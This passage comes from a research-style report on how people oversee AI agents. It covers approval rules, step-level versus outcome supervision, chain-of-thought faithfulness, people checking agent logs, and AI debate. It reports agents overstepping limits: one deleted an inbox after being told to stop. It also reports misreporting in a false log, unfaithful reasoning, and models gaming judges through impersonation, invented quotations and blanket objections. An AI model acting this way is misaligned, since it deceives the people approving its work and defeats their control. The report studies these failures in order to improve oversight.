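| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing the rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action, with a 95% interval from 8 to 32 points. The gap of about 15 points between the rules and the model's sorting was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most required actions through. They also all reported feeling in control, so that feeling is not evidence of protection.

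Participants mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach triggered approval prompts, and participants approved 133 of them. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, and "never" rules blocked only 31.

The approval rate also varied by action:

| Action nobody had requested | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Rules set in advance |
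|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

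(The last column counts only people whose rule was "ask".)

The phone call stands out in every group. Without it, people who approved every action let through 32% of the overreach, and people answering prompts under an "ask" rule let through 61%, so the call doesn't explain the gap between the groups.

People asked to approve each action were as willing to allow the permanent deletion of a work record as the purchase of a $12 insurance policy. With 34 people per action, each figure has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so there may be a real difference that the study was too small to detect. But there was no sign that people refused more often for actions they couldn't undo.

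### Why fewer prompts didn't bring more refusals

The group with rules refused a smaller share of the overreach it saw than the group asked to approve every action, even though it answered about 40% fewer prompts. A larger share of its prompts were also overreach, which should have made overreach easier to catch. This suggests that too many prompts were not the problem.

An "ask" rule prevents an action from running automatically, but the same person still has to make the same decision from the same description on the screen. Fewer prompts would help someone who was tired of them, but 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes may not have been enough to tire anyone.

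This explains why the rules didn't help, but not why the group with rules did worse. If people in that group had approved 40.3% of the overreach prompts sent back to them, the same rate as in the group asked to approve every action, 61% of all overreach would have been blocked, about the same as without rules. The group with rules therefore did worse because people approved a larger share of the overreach prompts they saw.

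Selection could explain part of that higher rate, since the people most opposed to a kind of action may have chosen "never", leaving more permissive people to answer the prompts. But it can't explain all of it, because even with the automatic outcomes included, 60% of the overreach in this group went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action.

Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, or assumed that an action which got past their rules was probably acceptable. The study can't test either explanation, but it does show that people often depart from an earlier intention. In 56 cases, someone had said before the task that the agent should never do a certain thing, then wrote an "ask" rule for that category. When the prompt arrived, they approved the action in 24 of those cases. They may have had good reasons to reconsider,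 but an "ask" rule left them free to override their earlier "never".

The clearest missed opportunity was a "never" rule for private information. None of the required actions involved reading bank records or private messages, so the rule would have stopped every attempt to read them without blocking any required action. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose it, and 36 of the 70 attempts to read private information succeeded. However, participants didn't know in advance what the day would require, and someone who expects to need help with a bank statement next week has a reason to continue allowing access.

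Yan's study has several weaknesses as a test of rules in general. The day was simulated, so nobody's own money or messages were at risk. The categories were so broad that one rule had to cover both messaging a roommate and posting in public, which may be why so many people chose "ask". Some participants joined the rules group after the initial random assignment. The result was similar without them, with rules blocking 25 points less overreach than approval of every action, but that comparison included only 16 people with rules. The groups also differed in several ways at once, so the study compares whole designs and can't isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

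### Rules that settle something

A narrower rule is easier to commit to. Yan suggests that after a user has repeatedly approved messages to the same person, the software could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about new recipients. The software could also show users examples of the prompts they will get before they choose "ask". For reversible actions, a short countdown could give the user time to cancel.

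A rule can also let one approval cover several actions that carry out the same decision. If a user has approved buying one train ticket for up to $80, the agent shouldn't need new permission to open the booking page, choose a seat and pay. But the limit has to apply to the whole task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of two agents that each have permission to buy one item. Unless they share an allowance, they can buy two items when the user wanted only one.

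The software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan built a system in which a language model sorts tools into categories from their names and descriptions. Simulated "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% that they shouldn't have. When the system asked the user about low-confidence cases, misses fell to 11% but unnecessary interruptions rose to 7%. The system sorts whole tools, so it can't distinguish an email to a colleague from one to a stranger without also checking the details of each action.

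Finally, a rule about when to ask for approval needs some means of making the agent follow it. *DelegationBench* (2026) gave models from five families standing policies on when to ask, and they acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. Some models asked again after the user had already approved, which added a prompt but no information. Two failures in 600 may be acceptable for calendar entries, but deletions need a rule that the software enforces. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but the agent began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued after being told to stop.

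## Approving the steps of the work instead of its result

At a checkpoint, a user can judge the agent's result alone or review the steps that led to it. Developers have the same choice when they train a model. Outcome supervision gives feedback based only on the final result, while in process supervision someone judges each step. Most of the research uses mathematics, where final answers are easy to check, so researchers can measure what judging the steps adds.

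The two kinds of feedback disagree when a faulty method gives a right answer. Suppose an agent has to bill a customer for 12 licences at $8 each, less a $15 discount, and writes:

1. 12 × 8 = 86
2. 86 − 15 = 81

The correct total is $81, because 96 − 15 = 81, but the bill reaches it through two errors that cancel out. Line 1 gives 86 instead of 96, and line 2 then subtracts 15 from 86 and gets 81 instead of 71. Someone who checks only the total will approve the bill, while someone who checks the steps will reject it at line 1. Training that rewards the total reinforces both errors, and the next customer, who has no discount, may be charged $86 instead of $96.

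### How step labels become a score

In mathematics, a program can label outcomes by comparing each final answer with an answer key. Step labels originally came from people. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct.

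Labels usually stop at the first mistake because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out, it can be unclear what "correct" means for later steps. If the agent had written 86 − 15 = 71, the subtraction would have been right, but the bill would still have been wrong.

The developer then trains a reward model on these labels. It reads the problem and the steps so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. Multiplying the estimates gives a score for the whole solution:

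score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the reward model gives the two lines of the bill 0.1 and 0.2, multiplying them gives the solution a score of 0.02. Another method uses the lowest step score, here 0.1. The two methods can rank solutions differently, because multiplying lowers the scores of long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, while three steps at 0.95, 0.95 and 0.70 multiply to 0.63, so the shorter solution scores higher despite its weak step. By lowest score, the longer one ranks higher, at 0.95 against 0.70. The choice made little difference in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), where the reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of test problems with multiplication and 77.6% with the lowest score.

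### The first large comparisons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained two models to solve grade-school word problems. One learned to imitate solutions written by people, which supervises every step. The other learned only from its own solutions that reached the right answer. The two models got the final answer wrong about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%). But among solutions with the right answer, 11.4% of the first model's contained a wrong step, compared with 19.8% of the second's.

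The step figures are imprecise. They come from 200 solutions per model, and the 19.8% is an average over raters. It would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters saw it, and 31.7% if it counted when at least one did.

One of the problems asked how many jellyfish are in a tank if 6 of them, a fifteenth of the total, change colour. The answer is 6 ÷ 1/15 = 90. A model wrote 15 ÷ 1/15 = 90. That division gives 225, but the model got full marks for its answer.

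A reward model trained only on final answers agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time, which surprised the researchers. They suspected that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They also warned that the result may be peculiar to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely help. In other settings, an assistant may get better satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

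Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, used harder competition problems and far more labels, about 800,000 on 75,000 solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The researchers admitted only labellers who agreed with them on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. They then kept mixing in questions with known errors to check whether the labellers' standards slipped, much as a tester would plant actions to check an approver.

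On 234 questions from recent exams, the reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the one trained on outcomes and 61.3% for choosing the most common answer. Because the two reward models had different training data, the researchers also ran a smaller comparison using identical solutions, labelled by their best reward model instead of by people. Training on steps again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's team found no such gap in final answers because it had far fewer step labels.

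Uesato's annotators had a reference solution and Lightman's had the right final answer, which makes it much easier to notice a mistake. Someone approving an agent's work usually has neither, so these results don't show that an ordinary approver could judge the steps as well.

### Whether people still need to label steps

An outcome label shows that a solution contains a mistake but not where it is. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) nevertheless proved, in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, that under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, "up to polynomial factors" in the number of steps.

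Those factors can still be large in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives an advantage for step labels that grows roughly as n / ln n, where n is the number of steps in a solution without redundant steps. With step labels, a 20-step solution needs about 6.7 times fewer examples, and a 100-step solution about 21.7 times fewer. This is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, because step labels can save a developer a lot of data even if outcome labels would eventually teach the same thing.

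Developers now get many step labels without people. The most common automatic method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that this measures whether the solution can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. A wrong step such as 12 × 8 = 86 gets a good label if the model usually recovers from it. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) instead measures how much each step shifts a model's confidence towards the right answer, which takes over 80% less time and computation. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic labels can still be less reliable than those from people or from language models acting as judges.

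In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check the steps of a solution without using any step labels. The model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels every step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. Its reward depends only on that last prediction. Checking the steps helps it predict correctly, so it learns to check them better.

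After training on 3,200 solutions, their best model scored 85.2 out of 100 on a test of finding the first wrong step in mathematical solutions, up from 60.3. A published reward model trained on Lightman's human labels scored 56.5, but it started from a different model, so the labels alone don't explain the gap. The improvement depended on the written reasoning, since training hardly improved the step judgements of a version that output only labels.

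The method worked much less well on the records of AI agents. The same model found the first error 49.1% of the time, up from 43.7%, so it still missed more than half. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent may fail because it left something out, gathered too little evidence or explored unproductively, and none of these has to appear as a wrong step.

Training on step scores rewards a model for writing steps that score well, no matter who supplies the labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if a reward model favours plausible-looking steps over valid ones, the trained model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. MONA, which also rewards single steps, has the same weakness when overseers can't tell plausible steps from valid ones. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of a learned judge to check each step against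 rules written in advance, but this requires someone who can write such rules.

### Judging a step by itself

Approving steps is informative about the result only if people can judge each step by itself, good steps lead to a good result, and the steps they see are the ones that produced it. Anyone can check that 12 × 8 is not 86, but it is harder to judge whether an agent that opens an irrelevant file is making a mistake or exploring sensibly.

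How much people agree about an agent's steps depends on what they have to judge. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three annotators decided whether an agent's actions on a computer served the user's task, after a colleague had removed uninformative actions such as waiting. Their agreement was 0.84 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two experts who labelled the quality of agents' steps for *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reached 0.77, and the researchers found steps involving tools and interaction especially ambiguous. In an audit of step labels for *PRO-Step* (2026), a system that searches for information, agreement was 0.82 on answers and 0.52 on searches, but only 0.12 on whether a reasoning step added useful information.

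An approver can judge more reliably whether a step goes beyond what they asked for than whether it is useful. However, high agreement among the people labeling the steps doesn't prove that the labels are right, because they can share a blind spot.

A strict labelling rule can make steps easier to judge. *VersaPRM* (2025) instructs labellers to mark a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort, even if it may be correct. This is Christiano's advice about sending back hard-to-check work, applied one step at a time, and it has the same drawbacks.

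Approving steps also requires deciding where one step ends and the next begins. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes uncertainty about the smallest unit of an agent's work that a reviewer should label. "Compare the suppliers' prices" may be one entry in a log and 40 clicks in a browser. The approver can judge the entry in seconds, but a mistake could be in any of the clicks.

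### When good steps make a bad whole

In the invoice example, each step was permissible but the result was forbidden. A result can also be unacceptable because a step is missing, and a reviewer who looks only at the steps shown then has nothing to refuse. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) gives the example of an AI-written medical note for a patient with neck strain that left out a planned MRI scan. No score for an individual step could reveal the omission, but the researchers also gave each medical problem a completeness score, and the score for the neck strain was low.

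Before looking at the steps, an approver can list what the finished work must contain. The list can cover foreseeable requirements, such as a backup before a deletion, but not ones the approver hasn't thought of.

Small error rates also build up. If every approved step has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a 30-step task has a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong step. A reviewer who approves steps one by one can therefore be confident about each step even when the result as a whole is unreliable.

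### Whether the displayed reasoning produced the result

Models often write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the standard definition, under which reasoning is faithful if it accurately represents the process behind the model's answer. Reasoning can be unfaithful by including factors that played no part in that process or by omitting others that did. Uesato and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that the written steps need not match what happens inside the network.

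Both problems are well documented. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that changed their answers when researchers reordered the options or slipped in a hint, then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the reordering or the hint. It also describes silent corrections, in which a model fixes a mistake internally but leaves it in the written reasoning. The agent's bill might be an example, since a model that wrote 86 but calculated with 96 would produce exactly those two lines.

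Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each written step mattered. They had a model finish its solution 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, and compared how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first of these sentences had no effect, while the second raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%, even though the two looked equally important.

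Such steps were rare in a small model's solutions to mathematics problems, where only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. AI judges that read the text were poor at finding them. Even a judge trained for the job did well only on solutions with wrong answers, where 55–60% of the steps it ranked highest mattered, compared with 8–16% in correct solutions. Nobody tested human readers, but the result is a reason to doubt that a busy approver can pick out the steps that matter by skimming a long chain of thought.

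In another test, Du and colleagues gave the model moral dilemmas, with or without a cue suggesting an answer. It agreed with the suggested answer 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it. At least one reasoning step clearly mattered in 58% of its responses without the cue, but in only 15% with it. The model still wrote out its reasoning when given the cue, but the answer was usually settled before the reasoning began.

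A step can be logically necessary and still have no measured effect if the model would have made an equivalent step anyway. These models were also small, and *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a figure from one system is weak evidence about another.

Unfaithful reasoning matters less when the steps themselves establish the result. A valid proof establishes its conclusion even if the model reached that conclusion another way, and a correct calculation of a bill justifies the total. But if an agent recommends a supplier "because it delivers fastest", the recommendation may depend on the order in which the suppliers were listed. A person who approves the stated reason then learns little about what the agent will recommend next time.

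An approver can test the reason an agent gives for its choice. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor the model called decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. In the supplier example, the approver would swap the delivery times and run the agent again. If it still recommends the same supplier, delivery speed wasn't decisive.

The software's own record is a better source than the chain of thought for what the agent did, although it doesn't show why.

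### People checking a computer-use agent's record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied what people gain from such records when the work isn't mathematics. Their three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft that browses the web and lists its steps with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm, and eight people took part in both the first and second studies.

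In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed this, and none of them got the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but only two of the items were in the cart.

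In the second study, participants saw an agent's finished work in three formats and judged whether the answer was correct. A flowchart emphasised the agent's process, a text with linked evidence combined process and result, and a checklist set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. However, each format was used for different tasks, which may explain the differences, and each percentage is based on only 23 judgements.

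Six of the 12 people justified accepting a wrong answer by pointing to a reasonable process. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." A sensible plan is some evidence of a good answer, but an agent can follow one and still make a mistake, such as copying the wrong price from the right website.

For the third study, the researchers recruited 12 new people and redesigned the display to combine the checklist with the full record. Each person judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the averages reported in the paper.

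| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers refused | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers refused | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Likelihood ratio of an approval | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average time to refuse a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught exactly as many wrong answers with either display. Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% only because they stopped refusing right ones.

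The checklist may have made people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The researchers prepared it by hand from the agent's account, so it showed a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One said they could check certain facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete.

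Twelve people are enough to discover a kind of mistake. If 6 of them accept a wrong answer because the process looks reasonable, the true share among similar people is probably between 21% and 79%, so the mistake is unlikely to be rare among them. It may be more or less common among people outside a technology firm.

Comparing two displays takes far more data. With 24 wrong answers per display, the margin of error on the difference in catch rates is about 28 percentage points, even if all the answers were independent. The new display could have been considerably better or worse without the study detecting it. The 95% interval for the time saved also includes zero. Among the differences for which the researchers give intervals, only the rise in confidence in wrong answers has an interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly.

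The participants could also browse freely for about five minutes per answer, and many redid the task, which may have hidden a difference between the displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday use, so the catch rate for people at work may be lower than the participants' 54%.

A study would need about 375 wrong answers per display to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 54% to 64%. At two per person, that is nearly 190 people. A company that already shows agents' records to its staff could collect these judgements over a few months by planting wrong results, and it should include some in which every listed step looks reasonable.

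## Having a second AI argue against the action

In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' last study, people who checked an agent's work accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. A second AI could search for the fault and show the approver where it is, leaving only one spot to examine.

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei turned this idea into a zero-sum game. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements to a judge, who may be a person or a less capable AI. The judge picks the winner by deciding which debater said the most true and useful things.

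"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side can't add anything that would change the judge's mind. The judge doesn't have to compare every beach and hotel, because each side picks the point most likely to win. This works only if, in the paper's words, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

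Irving and colleagues propose holding one debate per action while training an agent. Afterwards the agent can act without debating, since it should have learned to choose actions that would survive a debate. Used this way, debate lowers the base rate of bad actions. An organisation could also show the approver a debate before an action runs, which might raise the catch rate.

### From a large code change to one fact

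*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate about a large code change. Suppose one AI wrote the change, which is 2,000 lines long, and a second AI acts as critic.

1. The critic claims that a function on line 1,207 returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coding AI traces the function on that input and arrives at the right value.
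3. The critic picks one step of the trace, a call to an outside software library, and says that the library behaves differently.
4. The coding AI cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge can now look up which version is running, without reading the other 1,999 lines.

The judge has a good reason to refuse the change if the critic's objection is right. If that objection fails, a judge who approves the change is still trusting that the critic would have found any other serious flaw.

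### What the complexity result promises

Irving and colleagues support debate with a theorem from complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require. Their judge is limited to polynomial time, meaning that the judge's work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. A judge who can also check a solution supplied by an AI can decide the questions in NP. Each further round of objection and reply extends the range. The first debater has a winning strategy when

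∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in turn, and H is the judge's verdict. In words, the first debater can make an opening statement and then answer whatever the opponent replies, turn after turn, so that the judge finally says yes. If both sides play perfectly and the number of turns is polynomial, such a judge can decide every question in PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes.

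Counting primes shows how little checking can be enough. There are 78,498 primes below a million. If Alice claims 78,499, she must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and at least one of those counts must be wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add Alice's counts and test that number.

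Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. It assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who follows a fixed procedure without mistakes, but people may reject a sound argument because they already believe the opposite. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that, in this idealised setting, the number of places in the debate that the judge must consult grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

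The original paper also includes a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest AI took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games, but only 74.4% if the dishonest AI didn't have to name its false digit in advance. An approval step could apply the same rule by recording what the agent says an action will do before the critic replies, so that the agent can't change its claim afterward.

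### When neither side can find the flaw

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates between people, many about physics problems. They dealt with several dishonest tactics by changing the rules, but found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, which is so long that neither debater can find the fatal error in it.

A quick test can prove that the product of two enormous primes isn't prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater who says such a number is prime can split that claim into 1,000 smaller ones, each that the number has no factor in a particular range. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding it means factoring the number, which is practically impossible. If the honest debater challenges a range at random, the challenged claim will almost always be true.

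Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest side could explain why factoring is hard. But they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied. The judge then sees a long argument that one debater says probably contains an error and the other says probably doesn't, and finds no error in any step they check.

Similarly, a critic that has seen thousands of code changes may be confident that a new one contains a security hole, yet be unable to name the line. If the judge requires a line number, the hole gets through, but rejecting every change the critic flags as suspicious would block many sound ones. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough for a search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few.

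Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by having the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. They prove that, under suitable assumptions, the judge then needs to check only a constant number of steps, and that debaters with limited computing power can carry out the debate. This method requires a great deal of writing. For the code change, the coding AI would have to document how and why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

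Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, keeps the short exchange but changes who has to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice must then pick one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low.

Suppose one of Alice's ten smaller claims is false and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she splits that claim into ten in the same way, the next estimate is off by at most 0.01. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's error, so she gains little by hiding a flaw that she can't find herself.

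Bob can also use low probabilities against an honest argument, so the guarantee for honest provers needs a further condition, called stability. If each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

ρ × ε

for some small number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. A few faulty studies don't change what the majority found, and ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. The average reward guaranteed to an honest prover also shrinks quickly as ρ rises. With three levels of splitting it is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the chain.

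Secure code often resembles the chain, since one bad line can be enough to expose a database. If the coding AI can't find a more stable argument for its change, the protocol rejects the change even when it is sound. Rejecting sound code is safer than accepting flawed code, but it raises the false refusal rate. Overlapping tests could help, because the argument would then not depend on any single test. An earlier version of the paper defined stability wrongly, so the theorem had to be repaired.

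### When the judge hasn't seen the evidence

Debate has done best in experiments where the judge lacked a text that the debaters could quote. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested judges on hard questions about science fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters were people, many from New York University's debate team. They had the full story and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

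The comparison was "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one AI's answer is in much the same position as this judge. An ordinary approval step is therefore closer to consultancy than to debate.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Dishonest consultants persuaded them to accept the wrong answer 40% of the time. If half of the consultants were dishonest, judges accepted the honest ones' answers about 88% of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45 (40% divided by 88%). In the debates, the wrong answer won 16% of the time and the right one 84%, for a ratio of 0.19.

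The debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for the consultancies. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the honest debater can supply that evidence, but has to notice it, and the judge has to pay attention. In 46% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater hadn't made good use of important evidence, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. A quarter of the wrong decisions came after a single round, before either side could respond to the other's opening statement.

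When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate brought no gain (78% against 80%). GPT-4 often repeated quotations and rarely engaged with its opponent's points. Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters in 2024, again with stories that the judges couldn't read. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety via Debate* reports that their human judges were 88% accurate, against a baseline of 60%.

Part of this benefit comes from finding the right passage for the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the text themselves. A critic could likewise help an approver by quoting the log entry that shows where `report.csv` came from, provided the software confirms that the entry is real.

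### When the judge sees everything but is less skilled

A judge who can see all the evidence may still be unable to assess it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, tested weaker AI judges on tasks that included mathematics, code and logic. When no text was hidden from the judge, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than when some was, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

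Elasky and colleagues studied what determines success on such tasks. One AI solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. They tried five pairings of stronger and weaker models and scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairings and made no measurable difference in the other two. In the three that improved, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as they did under consultancy.

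The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked what the critic said. In the two failures, judges verified solutions far less often once they had a critique to read, and tended to summarise the disagreement instead of investigating it. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. One independent critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

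Weak judges may also struggle with the adversarial format. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AIs worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this did 6.3% better on average with the weakest judge but 2.8% and 3.7% worse with the two stronger ones.

### When the judge has only the arguments

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words. Neither copy had a hidden source text to quote from, unlike in the story experiments.

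Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% in a separate group after consultancy. The debate result is less impressive than it looks because that group happened to start well below 50%. The researchers had arranged for about half of the people to start with a false general belief. If the debate group had answered by tossing a coin afterwards, its accuracy would have risen by nearly nine points. The percentages fit a group of 92, which puts the margin of error on the 57.6% at about ten points, so the final accuracy can't be clearly distinguished from chance.

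People were right more often when they were confident, however. About a quarter of judgements after a debate were made with at least 85 out of 100 confidence, and 75% of those were right. Combining independent votes also looked promising. Group votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after the debate, up from 45.8%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

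The results for AI judges were mixed. Among judges with no particular belief built in, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (which may be chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. So an organisation that replaces the human judge with a cheaper AI can't assume a debate will help.

| Study | What the judge lacked | Text to quote from | Result |
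|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | The story | Yes, with verified quotations | People: 84% right, against 74% with one expert |
| Khan and colleagues | The story | Yes | People: 88% right, against a baseline of 60% |
| *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tasks with nothing hidden | Skill | Not needed | AI judges: mixed |
| Elasky and colleagues | Skill | Not needed | AI judges: better in 3 of 5 pairings |
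| Carro and colleagues | Background knowledge | No | People: 41.3% right before, 57.6% after |

### What critics learn when training rewards winning

The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to win these debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics problems. One model both wrote solutions and criticised them, and a weaker model judged. Training used only the judge's verdicts as a guide to correctness, though the researchers had the true answers and used them to measure progress.

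Without a critic, the model learned to manipulate the judge. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. Adding a critic raised the peak to 74.7%, and accuracy held up for many more training steps. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

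But the critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. A limit of at most 150 words restored the balance but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the question. In similar experiments by Wells and colleagues in 2026, the critic also exploited the judge with spurious criticisms.

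Early in training, Kenton and colleagues' critic often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even though it was instructed to confirm correct solutions. If a critic objects to everything, an approver can learn about the action only from the content of an objection, not from the fact that the critic objected. Checking quotations automatically would remove one way the critic can mislead an approver.

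### Giving an approver a critic

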